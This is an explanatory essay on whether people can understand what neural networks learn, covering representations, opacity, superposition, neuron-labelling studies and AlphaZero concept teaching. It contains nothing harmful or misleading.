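# Can people understand what machine-learning models have learned? Auxiliary tools, explanations and independent justification

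## What is the difference between reading a model, explaining its output and justifying its conclusion?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a predicted next word. Large networks contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which their designers do not set by hand. Beisbart and Räz explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022) that the creators of a machine-learning algorithm specify only how it learns to make predictions. People therefore choose how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out at the start of their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Interpretability is the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does.

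A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network might ask three different questions: what the network has picked up from the scan, why it produced this diagnosis, and whether the patient is ill. A method that answers the first question may not show whether the patient is ill, and a hospital can find out how often the diagnoses are right without looking inside the network.

### Layers, weights and activations

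Take a network that looks for disease in chest X-rays. The scan enters as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and passes through a series of layers, each of which is a row of simple computing units. In the basic design that Duede (2023) describes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, every unit takes the outputs of all the units in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The multipliers are the weights. In symbols, unit $n$ of layer $l$ computes

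$$a_n^l = g\left(\sum_m w_{nm}^l \, a_m^{l-1}\right)$$

where $w$ stands for a weight, $a$ for a unit's output, and $g$ is often the rule "keep a positive sum, replace a negative one with zero". A unit with two inputs, 2 and 3, and the weights 0.5 and −0.2 would output 0.4.

A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for one scan. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with every scan. The last layer produces the output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for fluid around the lungs.

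Training sets the network's weights. The developers run scans that doctors have already labelled through the network and use a formula called the loss to measure how far its scores fall from the labels. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. In the plain version of this procedure, the loss is calculated only from the final scores and the labels. The developers don't specify what any unit in a middle layer should respond to, so whatever those layers encode is a by-product of reducing the error.

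Duede notes that the mathematical details of a deep network can be inspected directly. But according to Beisbart and Räz, even scientists who have every parameter cannot easily match the activity of the network's units to features they recognise in the data.

### When an activation represents something

A representation is the way activations encode information about the input or the task, and a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" more loosely for any intermediate activation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that this looser usage is too weak to support the explanations people want to give, and proposes three conditions for counting something as a representation.

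Harding cuts the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part turns an input into an activation, and the upper part turns the activation into the output. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Suppose one layer of the X-ray network represents whether the lower edge of the lung looks blurred. Its activations then differ between blurred and sharp edges, and the network gets worse at detecting fluid if an experimenter removes only that information. Some scan with a sharp edge may also produce the activation for a blurred one, which would explain a false alarm. Harding's own toy example is a language model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb.

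Philosophers disagree about the last condition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a single task, because the resulting claims lose generality. In practice, the difference between carrying information and using it causes more trouble. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for methods that train a classifier on activations, because the classifier detects a correlation with the world that the rest of the network may not use.

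In an older sense of the word, from the philosophy of science, a whole model represents a system in the world. Nearly every term in a simple linear regression has a meaning in that sense, since each coefficient belongs to some measured quantity. Duede argues that researchers have no general warrant for reading the units and weights of a deep network in the same way. They may treat the network as a highly idealised model, which has a real target even though most of the model's parts correspond to nothing in particular in that target. A successful reading of the X-ray network would therefore be a finding about the network, and researchers would need further evidence to draw a conclusion about lungs.

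### One scan, three questions

A representation is intelligible when a person can state what it encodes and predict what changing it would do. Research on chest X-rays has made some progress towards this without explaining any individual diagnosis. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examined networks trained to detect lung abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers froze the weights and trained a new output stage to predict the patient's age from the activations of the second-to-last layer. Its predictions were off by 11.3 to 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years when predicting the average age for everyone. A network trained end to end on age had an error of 6.4 years. The disease networks had therefore kept some information about age, though much less than the scans contain. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world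 generalization* also found information about race and sex, and found it in networks for eye and skin images too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three experienced radiologists, who labelled age, sex and race on 480 X-rays, and describes the model's encoding as beyond human levels.

None of these measurements explains why a network reported disease in a given patient. A network might encode age in its activations without using it to compute the score. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it "remains unclear" how to establish whether a network uses such information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) still treat encoding and use as separate questions in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest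 X-Ray Foundation Models*. Reading out age also meets only half of the standard for intelligibility, because a person can say what the activation encodes but cannot yet predict how altering it would change the diagnosis.

An explanation of an output is an account of why the model produced it, and it is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. One can have at least a partial explanation without reading any representation. Suppose a doctor blacks out the lower left corner of a scan and the model's score for fluid drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while blacking out any other region changes nothing. The doctor now knows that the output depended on that corner, but not how any layer encodes it. Beisbart and Räz describe a family of techniques like this, which study how outputs relate to inputs without examining the model's inner workings.

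A faithful explanation of an output does not make the output true. Suppose that, in the scans used for training, patients with a collapsed lung usually had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the collapse. A new patient's lung has recovered but the drain is still in place, and the network reports a collapsed lung. Researchers trace the output to the drain. When they edit the drain out of the image, the network's score for a collapsed lung falls. Even if they went on to explain the whole computation, layer by layer, the report would still be false. The explanation does give them a good reason to discount this report, and probably other reports on patients with drains.

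In the reverse case, a hospital runs a network on 5,000 new scans and checks every patient with a separate test. Of the patients the network flagged, 96 in 100 have the disease. Nobody at the hospital knows what any layer encodes or why the network flagged any particular patient. When it flags another patient from the same population, scanned on the same machines, the doctor still has a strong reason to believe the result. The hospital has an independent justification, meaning grounds for the conclusion that depend neither on the model's explanation of its output nor on a reading of its internals. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is familiar from other instruments. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite the philosopher Ian Hacking on microscopes for the point that people can establish trust in an instrument without understanding how it works.

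Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that calling an explanation faithful describes the model, while calling a model reliable partly endorses its outputs as evidence. Support for that endorsement comes from the record of how the model's predictions have compared with the world.

In ordinary speech, people don't clearly distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. European data-protection law mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm, and Beisbart and Räz suggest that people who invoke it mostly want a justification, meaning the reasons that support the decision. They add that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about. That seems right where someone is entitled to an account of a decision, as a person refused a loan may be, but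 a patient who wants to know whether their lung has collapsed is asking about the lung rather than the algorithm's decision.

### Opacity

Before deep networks became common, philosophers already called computations that nobody can follow "epistemically opaque." *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it. The opacity is *essential* if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

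Under the first definition, opacity can depend on who is asking and when. A radiologist who has just bought the X-ray software does not know how it rescales images before the network receives them, but can find out by asking the developer. The stronger definition covers opacity that no amount of asking can remove. Humphreys had simulations in mind, and held that their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Beisbart and Räz extend this claim to deep networks, both to their training and to the steps from a single input to its output.

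The definition does not settle which elements count as epistemically relevant, as Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through*. His objection concerns simulations, but it also applies to the scan. When the computation is divided into a few large stages, a person can know the result of each, so the process no longer looks opaque. Single multiplications are far too numerous for a person to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart would instead call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro also defends a graded notion in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A graded notion fits interpretability research better, because a tool can then reduce opacity without eliminating it. Humphreys himself left room for the tested instrument, describing it as a long-standing question whether users must know what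 happens between an instrument's input and output to know that its display is accurate.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what exactly a person would have to know, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
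- *Run* transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data.

Creel argues that each can occur without the others. Cosmologists knew which function two standard software packages were meant to compute, but learned of coding errors in them only when a team compared their results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and studying the code would not reveal it. A neural network that reads X-rays could fail in a similar way if one hospital's machine stored its images with black and white reversed.

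With neural networks, people mainly lack knowledge of the algorithm that training produces, although they understand the training procedure well. Creel points out that someone with the input and the weights could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network and arrive at its classification, but would still not know why the network classifies correctly or how much each unit contributed. Duede is more pessimistic and says that deep networks also lack structural transparency, since nobody can tell how the weights implement rules that nobody has identified. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Creel also requires more than the ability to follow the steps. Creel thinks that slowing a computation down so that a person could check it line by line would not help much, because the checking might take more than a lifetime and the person might still miss how the steps work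 together.

### Auxiliary tools

People learn little from looking at the numbers directly, so researchers build auxiliary tools. An auxiliary tool is any separate model or procedure that makes the internal states of a target model, the one under study, readable to people. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from activations. The output stage that predicted age from frozen X-ray activations is an example. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, without anyone choosing a property in advance. The most complex kind is a verbaliser, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words.

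Most of these tools are themselves trained, and nobody chose their weights by hand. A probe can find information that the target model never uses, and a verbaliser can fluently describe something that the activation does not contain. The tools' readings therefore need separate checking before anyone relies on them to explain an output.

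## Why can people not read a network's internal states directly?

Anyone with the X-ray network's weights and a scan can print every activation, but nobody can tell from the printout whether the network has detected a blurred lung edge. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts neural networks with the physical sciences, where a theory may fail because it misdescribes the material under study. Code and mathematics specify a neural network completely, so predictions about it fail mostly because the system itself is hard to understand.

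Part of the difficulty is that the printout may contain familiar information, such as the blurred edge, in a format that people cannot read. Whether networks also represent concepts that people lack is a separate question.

### Too many numbers

Nguyen writes that neural networks have "millions if not trillions" of parameters. A person reading one parameter per second nonstop would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion. Networks have far fewer units, also called neurons. GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 307,200 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. At a minute each, looking at them all would take one person 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

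A person could feasibly look at each neuron once, but activations change with every input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute new activations at every token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 307 million neuron activations in GPT-2 XL.

People can't read the activations of a middle layer directly because nobody has a key to what each number means. Size alone doesn't make data unreadable, since a digital photograph also consists of millions of numbers and people read it easily once a screen displays it. They can do so because each number stands for the brightness or colour at one place in the picture. In a middle layer, neighbouring numbers need not be related, and each number's effect on the output depends on all the layers that come after it.

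Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016 two groups inspected recurrent networks (an older design for processing text) by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length and brackets. If every neuron tracked one such thing, reading a network would be slow but straightforward. People would label each neuron once, then read the labels of the active ones.

### Information spread over many neurons

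A network can encode a feature as a pattern of activity across several neurons, instead of reserving one neuron for it. In such a distributed code, each neuron takes part in many patterns. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed distributed codes and Hinton showed that networks can learn them.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who watches only neuron 1 cannot tell a cat from a chair. Because 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs, a network can encode far more concepts this way than with one neuron per concept.

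A network can spread each feature across several neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer of the X-ray network has two neurons and encodes two features, a chest drain and a pacemaker. A drain produces the activation (0.71, 0.71) and a pacemaker produces (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron has the same value in both cases, so it cannot show on its own which device is on the scan. But someone who knows the two directions can multiply the activation by each direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. For a scan with only a drain, the drain's direction gives 1 and the pacemaker's gives 0. The activation has lost no information, so the only obstacle to reading it is not knowing the directions.

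In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how widely language models spread each feature across neurons. They trained probes limited to *k* neurons and varied *k*. If a probe restricted to one neuron predicts a feature about as well as a probe with many, that neuron carries most of the information about the feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven models. Early layers tended to encode features in combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some higher-level features of the context. So a person can label some neurons individually but cannot know in advance which ones.

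Internal states are also hard to read because many neurons are active at once. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, each neuron in the layers examined was active above a set threshold 10 to 25% of the time. It also reports small sets of neurons with large effects on the output, but many of these neurons had roles such as suppressing generic words or selecting an answer, which nobody would find by looking for the topic a neuron responds to.

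### More features than dimensions

An activation with two entries is a point in a plane, and a plane has only two directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network encodes more features than its activation has dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap.

Let the two neurons encode three features: a drain (A), a pacemaker (B) and a healed rib fracture (C). Place them in the plane as arrows of length 1, at angles of 120 degrees:

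$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The reading for a feature is again the sum of the products of matching entries in the activation and the feature's direction. The same calculation on any two of the three directions gives −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. The next layer then applies a rectifier, which sets negative readings to zero.

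| Features on the scan, each at strength 1 | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | Readings after the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the rectifier removes the interference and the readings are correct. When two are active, each reads only half its true strength, so the next layer cannot distinguish a clear drain next to a pacemaker from a faint drain by itself using A's reading alone. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a scan with none of them.

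Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present on 1 scan in 100, independently of the others, two or more appear together on about 3 scans in 10,000. If the network instead gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C, it would miss C on 100 scans in 10,000.

To compare the costs, take the difference between each feature's reading and its true strength, square it, and add up the squares. Two features together cost 0.5, all three cost 3, and ignoring C costs 1 whenever C is present. If each feature has probability $p$, the average costs per scan are

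$$\text{superposition: } 0.5 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 \qquad\qquad \text{ignoring } C\text{: } p$$

When $p = 0.01$, superposition gives an error of about 0.00015, while ignoring C gives an error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. When $p = 0.5$, superposition is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. The two errors are equal when each feature appears on about 46% of scans. Most things that a language model needs to recognise are much rarer than that, since any given sentence involves almost none of them. Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this when the features are rare.

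A space with $d$ dimensions has room for exactly $d$ directions at right angles, but for many more if the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees, and this number grows quickly with $d$. When two directions of length 1 are chosen at random, their overlap (the reading that one gives for the other) exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size with a probability of at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. At least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions therefore fit with no overlap larger than $\varepsilon$. For overlaps of up to 0.2, that guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

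A network cannot use all its features at once, because small overlaps between their directions add up. If $k$ features with random directions in $d$ dimensions are active at strength 1, they typically cause an error of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ in the reading of another feature. In 1,000 dimensions, that error is 0.1 for 10 active features and 0.5 for 250. The overlaps therefore mainly limit how many features can be active together, and the network can store many more than that.

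If 22,000 features share 1,000 neurons, each neuron has to help encode many of them and will respond to unrelated things, which makes single neurons confusing to look at. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders search for the underlying directions, but someone has to decide how many to look for. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a search in a network of 512 neurons in which the researchers tried from about 2,000 to 100,000 features.

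### Attempts to label single neurons

The share of neurons that people can label depends heavily on what counts as a label. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic counted the neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activated them. The share was 35% in standard language models and 60% after the researchers changed the function that each neuron applies, though the change may have hidden other features. The count did not require anyone to test a hypothesis by using it to predict activations, so some of the hypotheses could be wrong.

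OpenAI set a stricter test in 2023, when it used one language model, GPT-4, to label the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then had to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The Hindustan Times reports that the project interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons this way.

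A neuron could score low because it responds to unrelated things. It could also respond to related things whose connection GPT-4 missed, or GPT-4 could have described it well and then predicted its activity badly from the description. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on GPT-4's abilities in 2023 as well as on the neurons.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people could predict which images strongly activate a given unit in a network. Participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Across nine vision models, neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

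More recent work allows a neuron to have more than one description. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups, each with its own concept, and generates a separate explanation for each group. This makes a polysemantic neuron easier to describe, but a person who sees the neuron fire must still work out which of its meanings applies.

Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they expected neurons to be a poor unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how concentrated a model's computation is when described in terms of neurons. They found that the neurons were as sparse a set of features as the autoencoders produced, and used them to trace how a model arrives at its outputs. This makes neurons more promising to study, although researchers still have to label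 the relevant ones, even when there are few.

### Are networks "already clean"?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that disputes much of this account. He had earlier launched OpenAI's labelling project and co-written a 2020 paper that made one polysemantic neuron famous. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* in IBTimes UK, he presents the essay as a working hypothesis and its audit of a language model as preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

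Unit 4e:55 of Inception v1, a famous neuron, responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now argues that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The Hindustan Times adds that a fox's face activates it but a dobermann's does not. These new examples are better evidence than a reinterpretation of the old ones, because nobody would have predicted pool tables from the label "cats and cars". A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

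In passages quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata lists superposition as one possible reason why a neuron looks polysemantic, alongside bad tools, bad explanations and bad learning. But he thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related offshoots during training. One neuron came to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Because these features are related, a person has some hope of finding the connection. Superposition would instead put unrelated features together because they rarely occur at the same time.

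The essay's main figures come from Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as two poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons now appear to have one main meaning.

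The figure rose from 1.7% to 70% because both the tools and the standard changed. It is easier for a neuron to have one main meaning than to have a short description from which GPT-4 could predict its activations in 2023. The network was the same, so its neurons cannot have become clearer, and chance would move the 70% by only about 4 percentage points either way. The 90% for Qwen3-32B also comes from a different model, and thezvi warns against treating it as a like-for-like improvement on the 1.7%.

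These results show what people can do with help, so they don't refute the claim that people cannot read internal states unaided. In one of Cammarata's own examples, a neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Few people could have seen that in the raw text, let alone in the activations.

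The V-shape neuron comes closer to a counterexample, since Cammarata says he recognised the pattern in about five seconds. But he had studied the model for thousands of hours, and he was looking at a grid of images that activated the neuron. Such a grid is an aid, because it replaces a column of numbers with pictures.

The essay does challenge the view that neurons are the wrong thing to label. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a second Goodfire post that supports this challenge. When the researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. They also generated descriptions of neurons automatically, and these could predict when the neurons fire. The finding by Arora and colleagues also supports the challenge.

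Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A loose definition is a problem because a clever observer can find a theme in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then links them by pointing out that Italy makes them all. That theme might be right, but testing it requires new examples. If the neuron ignores Italian tractors and responds to Spanish tiles, the theme is wrong.

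Other critics doubt that the result changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because a person may know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how the model combines them. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

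Labels also leave gaps. In a model with a million poles, 2 to 4% is 20,000 to 40,000 poles that nobody understands, and a label that fits ordinary text may be wrong for unusual inputs. Most language models also pass information from layer to layer in a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, whose individual entries are not neurons and need not mean anything on their own. Even a complete set of labels would be too much to read. If GPT-2 XL could also do without the weakest 92% of its activations, about 24,600 labelled neurons would remain active at every token, and someone would have to work out what they mean together.

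## Do models hold concepts that people lack, and can people learn them?

Even a perfect decoding of a network's activations could fail to help a person understand them. If a layer tracks a property that nobody has named or thought about, a correct label would have to explain the property from scratch. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, proposed a way to extract such knowledge from a chess program and teach it to people. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), represents what people know and what machines know as two overlapping sets. Most interpretability research looks for the overlap. The paper's example of something outside the overlap is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the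 commentators.

Chess and Go offer candidates for concepts that people have never formed. In image recognition, networks also use signals that people simply don't notice.

### Signals that people overlook

A change to an image's pixels that is too small for a person to see may make a classifier change its answer from "dog" to "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether this is more than a malfunction. They slightly altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. The new labels look wrong to a person, who sees an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "cat". Yet a second network, trained only on these images, classified normal photographs much better than chance. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of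 cats. The researchers called such patterns non-robust features, because a slight change to the image can reverse what they indicate.

A person could write down one of these patterns as a list of pixel values and still not see it in a photograph. It is also unclear how much the patterns have to do with cats. A pattern can predict the label in one collection of photographs because of how people took or processed them, but be useless in other collections.

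Photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, contain a signal that is easier to study. In 2018 a network identified patients' sex from them with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen man's photograph as more "male" than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing gives 0.5. Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter about *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that the result had still not been replicated. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then confirmed that the signal exists in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their model reached an AUC of 0.93 using 175,825 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health database.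 Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUC of only 0.80 with a mixed group of clinical patients.

A good share of this supposedly invisible signal consists of measurements that eye doctors already had names for but had no reason to combine. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 among young adults from measurements such as the angle of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. The groups of patients differ, so the gap between 0.78 and the networks' 0.93 does not measure how much the networks add.

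In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to teach ophthalmologists the signal a network uses to tell male from female eyes. They looked at visualisations of what influenced the network, listed possible differences between the sexes, and tested them on new photographs. They confirmed differences in the blood vessels and in the brightness around the optic disc. Ophthalmologists who had performed at chance level did significantly better after training on these differences. The network was a source of hypotheses that people tested by measuring eyes, so the specialists did not have to trust an interpretation of the network.

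### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps an agent solve a task, and assume that a direction in one of the network's layers represents it. They wanted the concepts behind plans, which unfold over several moves. From a given position, they therefore compared the continuation that the search preferred with a worse one that it had also explored. Let $z_t^+$ be the layer's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of the worse one. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

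$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, and the inequalities require this product to be at least as large along the better continuation at every step. Suppose a layer has three units, and after one move the activations are (3, 1, 2) on the better line and (1, 1, 4) on the worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) satisfies the inequality because it gives 3 on the better line and 1 on the worse one, while (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives 2 and 4. The term $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and minimising it favours vectors that use few units. In practice the inequalities need a minimum gap, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy them all.

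This is a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Worse continuations that branch off at later moves add inequalities that narrow the choice of solutions. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In layer 19 AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23 the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. They searched these two layers, and used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, and would score about 61% of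 the available points in a match between them. The differences between the two versions must have developed late in training, after they had learned the basics.

Many of the resulting vectors represented well-known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them, first by teachability. For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities held, and split them into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the test prototypes. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.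 This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The novelty filter tests whether directions from AlphaZero's games describe a concept better than directions from human games. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into basic directions, gives a list of directions $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for the human ones. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\|^2$$

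Each term is the smallest error possible when rebuilding $v$ from $k$ directions. The score is positive when the human directions leave the larger error. A concept had to score above zero for every $k$ the researchers tried, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The filter compares AlphaZero's encodings of positions from two collections of games and does not measure what players know. An idea that seldom comes up in tournament games could therefore count as novel even if a grandmaster fully understands it. The margin can also be tiny, because any positive score is enough.

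### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then taught 13 surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player received three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The players first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

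| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The paper prints "7/15" as the fourth player's final score, but the reported gain of 6% fits 7 out of 16. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

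In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 no longer shelters Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed how to combine them for a long-term advantage. This player's score on puzzles for the concept rose from 0 out of 4 before the lesson to 2 out of 4 after it.

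All four players improved, but the sample is small and each result rests on very few puzzles. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these changes, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though more likely than the published figure suggests.

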